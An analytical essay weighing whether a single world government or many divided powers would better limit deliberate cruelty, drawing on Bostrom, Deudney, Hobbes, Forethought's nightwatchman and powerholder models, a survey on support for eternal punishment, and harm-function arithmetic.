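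The political scientist Daniel Deudney has a more specific design. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, summarise it as a federal institution that restrains weapons of mass destruction without merging countries into one state. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Someone who captured one office would lack the means to dominate the rest, and independent governments would survive to resist. This answers Caplan better than a promise of fair elections does, because it leaves much of the outside world in place. Deudney's institution would therefore hardly be a singleton.

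Somin objects that such limits tend to erode. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises that seemed to demand it. The limits would also have to be very reliable. Keeping the risk of capture below 5% over a thousand years would require an annual risk below about 1 in 20,000, and no constitution has lasted long enough to demonstrate that.

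The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that people's struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance as equals with rights, will eventually produce a world state. As Jebari and Adler explain the theory, unequal recognition is unstable because those denied it keep fighting for it and suppressing them takes substantial resources. Only a world state that recognized all its citizens would endure, so a tyranny would eventually break down. Stalin and Mao are discouraging examples, since both denied recognition to millions and died in office. Drugs or genetic engineering that weakened the desire for recognition would undermine the theory further.

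Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to emerge, perhaps within a few centuries, and to make human extinction less likely. It could be a world state or a dense union of countries like the European Union. They respond to the objections that such a system would be unstable, arrive too late or be impossible, but they do not discuss totalitarian capture. They count stability as an advantage, but it is an advantage only while the system remains benign.

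### How long could a captured world last?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any ruler could keep values fixed forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he criticises the idea that an immortal AI would have permanently stable values. Cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change greatly. Software does not die either, but people keep altering it and it decays as the systems around it change. Hanson sees little reason to assume that advanced AI would be different.

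This is a good objection to claims that such a regime would last forever, but it is weaker against Caplan, whose estimate requires it to last only a thousand years. Values can also drift without becoming kinder. Hanson does not conclude that central power is safe, either. MacAskill favours institutions strong enough to limit competition between cultures while humanity reflects on its values, but Hanson thinks such institutions could cause the lock-in they were meant to prevent.

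A calculation shows why the duration of totalitarian rule matters. Suppose a free world government has a 0.1% chance each year of turning totalitarian, and a totalitarian one has a 1% chance each year of liberalizing. In the long run, the world would spend about 9% of its time under totalitarian rule (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If the chance of liberalizing fell to 0.01% a year and nothing else changed, the share would rise to about 91%. A hundred independent states with the first pair of rates would also spend about 9% of their time under totalitarian rule on average, but they would almost never all be totalitarian at once. Caplan mainly argues that unification would lower the chance of liberalizing. He gives much less reason to think that a world government would be more likely than an ordinary state to turn totalitarian.

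The argument can still matter a great deal if capture is improbable. Assuming a constant population, a regime that ruled everyone for a thousand years would cover sixty times as many years of human life as regimes that ruled a third of humanity for fifty years. Even if the global regime were ten times less likely, it would account for six times as many expected years of life under totalitarian rule. Repeated waves of totalitarianism in a divided world would narrow that gap. The global regime might also become less cruel if its rulers felt secure or lost their zeal, or if its subjects became docile. If it inflicted a tenth as much suffering per person each year, its expected suffering would fall below that of a single wave of totalitarianism in a divided world.

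## The opposing view: one power would end conflict

Caplan treats foreign rivals as a protection against totalitarian rule, but an older line of political thought holds that rivalry itself causes cruelty. Rulers who fear each other bomb cities, torture prisoners for information and hunt for traitors at home, and even humane rulers may do these things if they feel threatened enough. A world of decent governments could therefore still contain a great deal of deliberate suffering, and a single power might remove the reason for much of it.

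### Why peaceable actors fight

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them fall into a war of all against all. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the three motives he gave for fighting: to win scarce resources (competition), to protect oneself (diffidence), and to gain a reputation that discourages attackers (glory). Each act of violence gives others more reason to be violent. Hobbes wanted everyone to lay down their arms and submit to a state with a monopoly on force, preferably under an all-powerful monarch, though most people who accept his explanation of conflict reject the idea of such a monarch.

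Diffidence is the most troubling of these motives because it requires no ill will. Scholars of international relations call the spiral it produces the security dilemma. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres illustrates it with two neighbours. One distrusts the other and starts carrying a knife for self-defence. The other sees the knife as a threat and buys a gun. Both want peace, but each is now more dangerous to the other.

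A simple calculation shows when fear alone is enough to start a war. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 10 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither strikes. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the rival will strike, so striking first brings a smaller expected loss once that probability exceeds 10%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side has reason to worry that the other will strike out of fear. But if each side could still retaliate after being hit, a state that struck first might lose 90 instead of 10, and neither would gain from striking unless it was more than 90% sure that an attack was coming.

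Bostrom calls the first of these situations "safe first strike" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The Cold War moved toward the second in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had nuclear forces, especially missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack. Before then, American war plans had leaned much further toward a pre-emptive strike in a crisis. Bostrom points out that if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war.

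The averaging view does not cover this danger, because it treats harm as a product of rulers' values. If only one actor in a million would launch a first strike, a handful of nuclear powers would be fairly safe. But a strong incentive to strike affects actors with ordinary motives, and it can push a hundred rulers in the same direction even if their values are independent.

Not all the suffering in such a war would be deliberate. A famine caused by smoke from burning cities, for example, would probably be a by-product. Ending war would therefore reduce deliberate suffering less than total suffering.

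### What a singleton could prevent

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom argues that any singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each actor's sensible choice leads to a result they all dislike. Arms races are the clearest example, and they are costly even when they never lead to war. A singleton could also stop one state or group from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else.

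Bostrom makes another argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which describes a future in which competition favours beings that work constantly and have lost the capacity for enjoyment, or even consciousness. No single competitor could opt out without losing ground, but a singleton could change which traits succeed. The argument is mainly about lost happiness and incidental suffering, and it applies to deliberate suffering only if competition also rewards aggression or cruelty.

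*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* extends the case to technologies that do not exist yet. It proposes that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world left its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

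This could happen through a safe first strike, or through an invention that lets almost anyone destroy a city. Bostrom illustrates the second by imagining a nuclear bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery. If one person in ten million were willing to use it, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Bostrom imagines governments responding by executing people on the spot for possessing the materials, and a frightened public supporting the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Reliable surveillance might make such measures unnecessary, and Bostrom suggests it could reduce the need for harsh punishment generally.

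Surveillance inside each country would not solve the first-strike problem and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Bostrom's remedy is a global institution that could forbid all states from using the dangerous weapon. It could inspect countries for hidden weapons, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Voluntary agreement has a poor record. Decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and abolishing most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

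Like Caplan, Bostrom warns that a harmful ideology might take permanent control of a global government. In the paper, he does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger overall.

Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower imposing its will on everyone else could be enough to prevent devastation. A cruel superpower could do that as well as a humane one. The case for a singleton is therefore much stronger for preventing mass death than for preventing deliberate suffering, which depends on who is in charge.

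### Did larger states reduce violence?

The main historical evidence for Hobbes's view comes from comparing societies with and without states. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker compiled estimates from 21 prehistoric burial sites. Violence caused between 0% and 60% of the deaths, and about 15% on average. Pinker's worldwide figure for the twentieth century is about 3%, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He gives the state much of the credit for the decline.

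In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputed the prehistoric figures, arguing that the sites had unusually many casualties and that the list counted some sites twice. The figures also vary widely, which is another reason for caution. If some stateless groups left no sign of violence and others suffered terribly, the lack of a state cannot fully explain the violence.

Violent death is also an imperfect measure of deliberate suffering. States that suppressed feuds and raids also ran prisons, enforced slavery and tortured suspects, and a count of killings leaves out most of that. A fall in the rate of violent death from 15% to 3% would be a large improvement, but cruelty may not have fallen by the same proportion.

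Average violence can also fall while the extremes get worse. Suppose a world of small bands loses 500 people per 100,000 to violence every year, with little variation. Large states replace the bands and cut everyday killing to 10 per 100,000, but create a 1% chance each year of a war that kills a fifth of humanity. Such a war adds 200 per 100,000 to the annual average (1% of 20,000), so expected deaths fall from 500 to 210. But a year in which a fifth of humanity dies, which was practically impossible before, should now happen about once a century. If the annual chance of such a war were 3% instead, expected deaths would rise to 610, and the large states would have both a higher average and worse extremes than the bands.

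Nobody knows the chance of such a war, because the largest wars are too rare. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

All this evidence also concerns many small groups being replaced by fewer states, so it provides little information about replacing those states with one. Unifying them would end war between states, which causes the extreme in the example, but civil war and repression would remain. Violence could therefore be least extreme with thousands of weak powers, most extreme with a few strong ones, and somewhere in between with one. The effect of unification would then depend heavily on whether it replaced many weak powers or a few strong ones.

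### Conflict among the stars

In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Torres uses Hobbes to argue against colonizing space. Torres argues that keeping the peace among distant colonies would require some kind of Leviathan, and that nobody could build one across such distances. Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* notes that these premises show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

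Policing fails because it takes too long. The planet Gliese 581 d, one of the examples in the Nautilus essay, is 20.4 light-years from Earth. If colonists there attacked their neighbours, Earth would find out 20 years later. Ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to arrive, so help would come about a century after the attack. Policing other galaxies would take far longer, because they are millions of light-years away.

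Colonists would also grow apart. Natural selection on different worlds would slowly produce new species, and people would produce them much faster by altering their own bodies and minds. The descendants might have different emotions and languages that outsiders could barely understand. Some might doubt that the others were conscious at all, and so see nothing wrong with hurting them. This divergence is the part of the argument most relevant to cruelty because it would remove a reason for restraint as well as add a reason for fear.

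Deterrence works only if an attacker expects the victim to identify it and hit back. Torres thinks both would be difficult among billions of civilizations. Victims might not know who had attacked them, and weapons such as redirected asteroids might destroy them before they could respond. New weapons have often arrived before the defences against them, and a short gap could be fatal. A civilization that merely worried about its neighbour's future intentions might then strike first.

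Deudney shares many of these fears in the book *Dark Skies* (2020), but starts with the solar system. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney predicts a "solar archipelago" of settlements as cut off from one another as human societies were before globalization, with Earth at a military disadvantage. Deudney's main safeguards against war are arms control and closer political ties, but large-scale colonization would make such unity harder, according to a 2023 review of *Dark Skies*.

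Deudney also expects division in space to encourage tyranny. He thinks small colonies are more likely to be totalitarian than free, and that military pressure from space could push Earth toward a strict world government that might become totalitarian. Kant, by contrast, thought the danger of war restrained despots. *Not so dark skies*, a critical review of Deudney's book in The Space Review, doubts that outside threats explain much either way. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany faced no greater threats than several countries that stayed free, and North and South Korea developed in opposite directions despite very similar circumstances. These comparisons show that threats alone are not enough to produce totalitarianism, though they could still make it more likely.

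The astronomer Milan Ćirković answers Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Messages take only minutes or hours to cross most of the solar system, so colonies on Mars would not face the problems of colonies in distant galaxies. An invader from another star would arrive exhausted at a well-prepared system, whose defenders could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* adds that isolated colonies with no shared resources would have little to fight about.

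Those are good objections to the idea that interstellar war is the default, but they are less reassuring about suffering. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if defence is much stronger than attack, each star system can live in peace, but nobody can stop a malevolent one from creating astronomical suffering inside its own borders.

Ćirković's other objection to the Hobbesian case is that the worst atrocities in history, such as the Holocaust, Stalin's purges and the killing fields of Cambodia, came from attempts to impose uniformity by force, not from diversity. A Leviathan strong enough to prevent humanity from diversifying might have to do the same. This is a strong objection to a singleton that enforces one way of life, but a singleton could permit great diversity and forbid only violence. The atrocities also took place in a divided world, and the Holocaust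 happened during a war between great powers, so they do not show that uniformity and rivalry are separate causes.

Some critics of space colonization would rather delay it than choose between anarchy and a single dominant power. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book about suffering risks in space, argues that humanity should not begin colonizing until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering.

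### Could many powers keep the peace?

Separate powers have sometimes lived in peace without a common ruler. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. In one theory, peace comes from democracy, because democracies tend not to fight each other. In another, it comes from trade, which makes war expensive. Torres replies that future colonies might be neither democratic nor dependent on trade. That may be true of distant colonies, but it is no reason to reject either theory for Earth.

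Scholars disagree about how much of the nuclear peace was luck. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. The record cannot settle the dispute, because 75 years without nuclear war would be only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%. The chance of getting through that period would be 93% at the lower risk and 47% at the higher.

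Unification could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be dangerous if its opponents were powerful, although trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. Most large states grew by conquest, but Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have closed that route because they make states easy to destroy but hard to conquer. He used to find it plausible that a nuclear war might shock the survivors into building a better order, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but he now thinks it might only start another arms race.

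The timing of the harms also matters. If unification carried a 10% risk of a world war but removed a 0.1% annual risk of one, it would take about a century to offset the initial risk. This assumes the new government would not become violent in that time.

Under Deudney's alternative to a world state, governments would share control of nuclear weapons, cut their arsenals, and slow the process of launching them. In the first-strike example, this would reduce both the damage a surprise attack could do and the fear that one was imminent. Governments could continue to persecute people inside their own countries, however, because the restraints would apply only to weapons.

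Forethought proposes a common law that would reach further. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman", more powerful than anyone in the colony it served. It would enforce a short universal code against stealing others' resources, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and would otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves. Because each nightwatchman would be in the colony, it could prevent crimes that a distant government would learn of too late. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include such a system, even though it would have no capital or individual ruler.

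Forethought acknowledges that the plan would lock in whatever code its designers chose, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only that code. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single flaw could endanger every colony at once. Varied designs would avoid that, but using more designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty and let its star system go rogue.

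## The view that division gives cruelty more places to occur

Forethought worries that more designs for its nightwatchmen mean more chances of a faulty one. Similarly, each additional independent ruler is another chance for somebody cruel to hold power. A world divided among many rulers might therefore escape total disaster and still be almost certain to have a government somewhere that torments people.

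### The chance of at least one cruel ruler

If n independent rulers each have a chance p of being cruel, the chance that none is cruel is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is cruel is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance passes 50% at 69 rulers and reaches 63% at a hundred.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one is cruel | Average share of the world under cruel rulers when there are any |
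|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the two percentages in any row gives the same expected share, 1%. But anyone who thinks a civilization has failed if it permanently contains even one torture state would prefer the single ruler. That is an odd standard to apply alone, because it treats one such state and a thousand as equally bad.

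The same arithmetic applies to a hundred successive rulers of one world, except that a cruel one would rule everyone. On this measure, a singleton is safer than many rulers only if it rarely changes rulers or if good rulers reliably choose good successors, so a good singleton would need the same permanence that makes a bad one so frightening.

### Enclaves that never end

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) applies this concern to the far future. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including extreme violence. Fanatics might die out or take over the world, and the essay describes the first as more likely. It also describes an outcome in between, in which they permanently keep a small part of the universe.

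By the essay's count, fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these states have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, which limits the damage they can do. A similar share of a civilization spread across space would be far more dangerous. If people settled ten billion galaxies, for example, 1% would be a hundred million galaxies.

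The essay gives several reasons to expect many centres of power. The world has always had them, and several American companies and China are all capable of developing advanced AI. If AI improves fairly slowly, several of them could reach similar abilities before anyone pulls far enough ahead to dominate. Nuclear deterrence might also protect weaker states for some time afterwards. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that transformative AI would be multipolar at 74% in January 2026, up from 67% the previous August and roughly 50% in 2024. That forecast is about how such a world would begin, so it is little evidence of whether the world would still be divided a million years later.

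Enclaves would last only if their rulers survived opposition from inside and outside. Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, including those of the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011, but neither of these two was fanatical. No protest movement ended the rule of Hitler, Stalin or Mao, and it took a foreign invasion to remove the Khmer Rouge. The regimes in North Korea and Iran, founded in 1948 and 1979, were still in place when the essay appeared. Advanced AI could make revolt even harder, and a ruler who could run a copy of their brain on a computer might never need a successor. Outsiders might leave such a regime alone because the losses from attacking it would be too great or because they cared too little.

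The essay suggests, in what it calls speculation, that an isolated regime could keep finding enemies to punish through a "purity spiral", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures. During Mao's Cultural Revolution, this kind of competition kept widening the definition of an enemy. The same could happen in a future enclave, even if everyone there had once counted as a believer. Real purges have tended to subside, partly because they exhaust the societies that carry them out, but an enclave that did not depend on human labour might not have that limit.

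None of this shows that a single world power would be better. If harm is proportional to power, a single power would reduce expected harm only if cruel people's expected share of a divided world is larger than their chance of ruling a united one. The essay does not make that comparison or call for a world ruler. It warns that trying to disempower fanatics at any cost could start a war.

A commenter on the essay proposed nearly the opposite remedy, which was to spread power widely enough for people to fight back against anyone who threatened them. The commenter blamed the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism more on imbalances of power than on fanaticism. A reply argued that evenly matched powers fight more destructive wars, and that the values of whoever is dominant matter most. Both points have some force, but dividing the world among rulers would not give people the power to fight back.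 Each of a hundred sovereign states can have a government overwhelmingly stronger than its own people, and the existence of the other states does not give a prisoner in one of them any more power.

### How many people want eternal punishment?

The 1% chance of cruelty in these examples is invented. The best available evidence on how common cruel wishes are comes from a survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The researchers asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia whether the wicked should suffer forever, and kept the answers of 1,084.

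Those 1,084 had passed two attention checks, given a plausible age and said they had answered honestly. Participants estimated what percentage of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, separately, what percentage deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers also excluded anyone whose two figures added up to more than 110%, because those answers badly contradicted each other.

To count as "consistent and concerning", a participant had to do three things:

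- agree with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, by choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale;
- answer "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain;
- say that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

The survey included three statements of the first kind, and the researchers calculated a separate rate for each.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
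|---|---|---|
| If hell does not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion alone cannot explain these results, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Participants also had more than a few tyrants in mind. More than half of them thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people today, deserved endless unbearable pain, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or more.

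The exact numbers are doubtful because online samples do not represent whole countries, translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people who are paid per survey have an incentive to click through quickly. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants met the criteria for inclusion. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Pakistan's low rate may therefore reflect inconsistent answers more than mild opinions. A separate analysis with stricter inclusion criteria, which left 748 people, produced similar but somewhat less punitive results.

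Even a perfectly accurate survey of this kind would measure only opinions, and people can agree with a statement without having to act on it. Some participants may have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil, and others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. Many believers who accept that hell is just would consider it blasphemous for humans to build one, because they think judgment belongs to God. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed it. The survey does not measure how many people would carry out the idea, or continue after seeing the first victims. It does suggest that approval of endless torture, at least in the abstract, extends well beyond a few sadists.

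The essay replies that acting on an opinion could become easier. If a superintelligent AI did whatever its owner asked, ordering a hell might take no more effort than ticking a box. People can already kill from further away than they once could, and the crew that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. The point about effort is fair, but people think harder about a decision when they know it is real.

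Even a small fraction of dangerous people could matter if there were many rulers. Suppose 12% of people hold this view and one in a hundred of those would ever act on it, making 0.12% of people dangerous. If rulers were a random sample of humanity, the chance that at least one of a hundred rulers was dangerous would be 11%. With a thousand rulers, it would be 70%. Real rulers are nothing like a random sample, and the ways people gain power could make the true figure higher or lower.

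### A share of the universe for everyone

The most extreme form of division would make everyone a ruler. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill tentatively suggested splitting the universe into ten billion equal parts, one for each person alive, and letting the owners trade. He raised this as one way to organize a "long reflection", perhaps a million years spent working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. He guessed that each person might get a thousand galaxies and thought the outcome would be "pretty good". But he was unsure whether anyone could enforce the division, and he doubted that it was the best process, because many owners might never discover the moral truth, if there is one.

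The plan's advantages are that nobody could impose a single vision on everyone else, and people could sell distant galaxies they had no use for. But if owners are fully sovereign, each can do anything within their own share, including creating beings in order to torture them. If only one person in a million did that, there would be ten thousand such owners, with ten million galaxies between them. MacAskill was giving the number of galaxies from memory, but even if his figure was a thousand times too high, these owners would still have ten thousand galaxies.

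Those owners would hold only a millionth of the universe. If harm is proportional to power, a single ruler with a one in a thousand chance of being equally cruel would cause a thousand times as much expected suffering. MacAskill's plan is therefore very good at preventing the worst outcome, but it still makes an appalling one practically certain. It looks worst next to a third option, in which people divide most decisions but nobody may do whatever they like to the beings in their territory.

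Trade might help if other owners paid the cruel ones to stop. The fanaticism essay suggests that this could work with many sadists, whose desires tend to be self-centred and opportunistic. Fanatics are harder to pay off because they regard compromise as betrayal. Some of their aims also leave nothing to bargain over. The Nazis wanted to eliminate the Jews, so no arrangement could have satisfied both groups. Payments could also encourage people to threaten cruelty they would otherwise never have considered.

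MacAskill has since raised that last problem himself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still discussed the benefits of trade but warned that some agents might change their own preferences, for example by coming to value suffering, in order to bargain for more. According to the essay, he now seems more pessimistic about proposals like the one from 2018. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if such threats are not prevented and some are carried out, the future could end up worse than if it contained nothing.

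He still sees promise in trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the longer essay behind that summary, treats some form of trade or compromise among people with differing values as the most likely route to a mostly great future, if the conditions are right. He has doubts about letting owners bargain without any rules on what they may do or threaten to do.

The fanaticism essay proposes one such rule, a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. It suggests this might be the most important provision in any constitution for a spacefaring civilization. Owners could otherwise live as they pleased. The essay prefers the ban to relying on pooled votes, which it considers safer than full sovereignty but still open to manipulation by fanatics. It leaves open how anyone would monitor and enforce the ban between galaxies. An enforcer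 strong enough to overrule every owner would have no rival on that one matter, so a world that had prevented private hells would already be partway to a singleton.

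## Does harm grow in proportion to power?

Ten thousand owners who torture people in their own galaxies might together hold only a millionth of the universe. If harm grows in proportion to power, they would cause a millionth of the suffering that one cruel owner of everything would cause, but otherwise they could cause more or less than that. How harm grows with power also determines whether dividing power changes expected suffering or only makes the outcomes less extreme.

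A harm function h(x) gives the harm that cruel actors do when they hold a share x of the world's power, as a fraction of the harm they would do if they held all of it. So h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The share x counts all the cruel actors together. If three of a hundred equally powerful rulers are cruel, x is 0.03.

### Three shapes

In the simplest case, h(x) = x, so a cruel actor with a tenth of the power does a tenth of the harm. Dividing power among many actors then doesn't change expected harm, because the average share of power held by cruel actors stays the same.

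Harm could grow faster than power if cruelty depends on dominance. A cruel government may hold back when strong neighbours might stop it, but it has no such reason to hold back when it dominates them. If h(x) = x², for example, a government with a tenth of the power does a hundredth of the harm.

Harm could also grow more slowly than power. A small territory might be enough for everything a cruel ruler wants to do, either because creating victims takes few resources or because the ruler's wishes are soon satisfied. If h(x) = √x, a ruler with a tenth of the power does about 32% of the harm that a ruler with all of it would do.

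A mathematical result called Jensen's inequality explains why the shape matters. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates it with two equally likely points on a curve that bends upward, like x². The average height of the two points is the height of the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies above the curve. So for a curve that bends upward, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The inequality is reversed for a curve that bends downward, like √x.

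If a single ruler has a 1% chance of being cruel, x is either 0 or 1, the two extremes. Adding independent rulers with the same 1% chance pulls x toward its average of 0.01. That lowers expected harm if the curve bends upward and raises it if the curve bends downward.

| Harm function | 1 ruler | 10 rulers | 100 rulers | Limit as rulers multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = x² | 1% | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
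| h = x | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| h = √x | 1% | 3.1% | 7.7% | 10% |

The first row follows from the standard identity that the average of x² equals the variance of x plus the square of its average. With n rulers, this sum is 0.0099/n + 0.0001. Variance is therefore part of the expected harm in this case, so someone who cares only about expected suffering has a reason to reduce variance.

If harm grows with the square root of power, the expected harm under ten rulers is 3.1% of the maximum. There is a 9.1% chance of exactly one cruel ruler, who would hold a tenth of the power and do 31.6% of the maximum harm. This case contributes 2.9 percentage points, and cases with two or more cruel rulers contribute the other 0.2.

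These effects have the same direction even if the rulers are not independent. A curve that bends upward from 0 to 1 never rises above the straight line between its ends, so h(x) is never more than x. Expected harm therefore cannot exceed the average cruel share, which is 1% however the rulers' values are related. If rulers tended to turn cruel together, the differences in the table would shrink but could not reverse.

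The result depends on whether cruel rulers' shares of power are added together before calculating the harm. Adding them first makes sense if the rulers protect one another, or if outsiders' ability to stop them depends on their combined strength. If each acts alone, it is better to calculate the harm from each ruler's own share and then add the results. For a hundred rulers, this changes the 0.02% in the table to 0.01% and the 7.7% to 10%. The second difference grows much larger with more rulers. With a million of them and a square-root function, expected harm is ten times what a single cruel ruler of everything would cause, because about ten thousand would be cruel and each would cause a thousandth of that ruler's harm.

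### How much power does cruelty need?

A harm function can curve upward over one range of power and downward over another. Suppose that cruel rulers can do no harm while their combined share is under 5%, because the others would stop them, but that with 5% or more they do as much harm as if they held the whole world. Expected harm is 1% with one ruler, 9.6% with ten and 18% with twenty, since any one cruel ruler is then strong enough to do full harm. With a hundred rulers, at least five have to be cruel, and expected harm falls to 0.34%. Splitting the world among a hundred rulers would therefore be better than having one, even though splitting it among twenty would be much worse.

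The threshold for being left alone seems to be much lower than 5%. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that North Korea has got away with severe human rights abuses partly because it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who intervenes. Its economy produces only about $30 billion a year, far less than a tenth of 1% of the world's output. If that is enough to deter intervention, each of a hundred equally powerful rulers could commit similar abuses without the others stopping them.

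But North Korea can act with impunity only against the people it already rules. It runs a network of prison camps and terrorizes most of its 26 million inhabitants, who are about 0.3% of humanity. This looks more like harm in proportion to power than like a small state doing as much harm as one that ruled the world.

Rivals might also limit cruelty by forcing a ruler to spend resources on defence. The essay estimates that North Korea spends around 25% of its output, an extreme share, on its military and nuclear programme. If a ruler with no rivals could use all of that output for cruelty instead of three-quarters of it, harm would rise by a third. Harm would then grow slightly faster than power, but much more slowly than x².

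### Forethought's model of many powerholders

The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, with the signs reversed. Forethought's article on moral diversity asks how many powerholders would give the future the best chance of being close to as good as possible. Its main model has four types:

- "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as they can with diverse, flourishing beings.
- "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
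- "Easygoers" might want a pleasant life for everyone in the Milky Way, but care little about what happens beyond it.
- "Destroyers" are willing to ruin the future for everyone.

The model is an auction of the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones, which stay cheap. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value, so three bodhisattvas and one rival would achieve 75%. One bodhisattva and no rivals would achieve all of it, even among a million easygoers. If there were neither bodhisattvas nor rivals, the value would be about zero.

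If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected value with N powerholders is p/(p + q) multiplied by the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. In Forethought's example, p and q are both one in 10,000, so p/(p + q) is a half. With 1,000 powerholders, the chance is 18% and the expected value is 9%. With 10,000, the chance is 86% and the expected value is the 43% mentioned earlier.

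Forethought does not know the true rates, but it estimates that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1–100% of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplying the three ranges gives anything from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders could therefore remain useful until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. If rivals are much more common, the benefits stop at a smaller number. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

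A separate model covers that last situation. Each powerholder has a private project but also cares slightly about a shared good, valuing a unit spent on the shared good at m times a unit spent on the private project. If all N powerholders agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up 1 and gains N × m, so the agreement is worthwhile once N reaches 1/m. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, so adding powerholders could again help until there are about a million.

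Forethought also expects a few more powerholders to improve one another's thinking. A lone dictator may be surrounded by flatterers, so most of this benefit comes from the first ten to a hundred people. Adding powerholders, up to about 10,000, also makes it more likely that at least one will have AI systems search every known value system for insights that others have missed.

Destroyers are a reason to prefer fewer powerholders, because a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. This is why the main model's optimum is only about 10,000 powerholders. Across all the models, Forethought puts the optimum at 10,000 to 1 million. It warns that the result is very sensitive to its guesses, and suspects that the true optimum is higher because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power.

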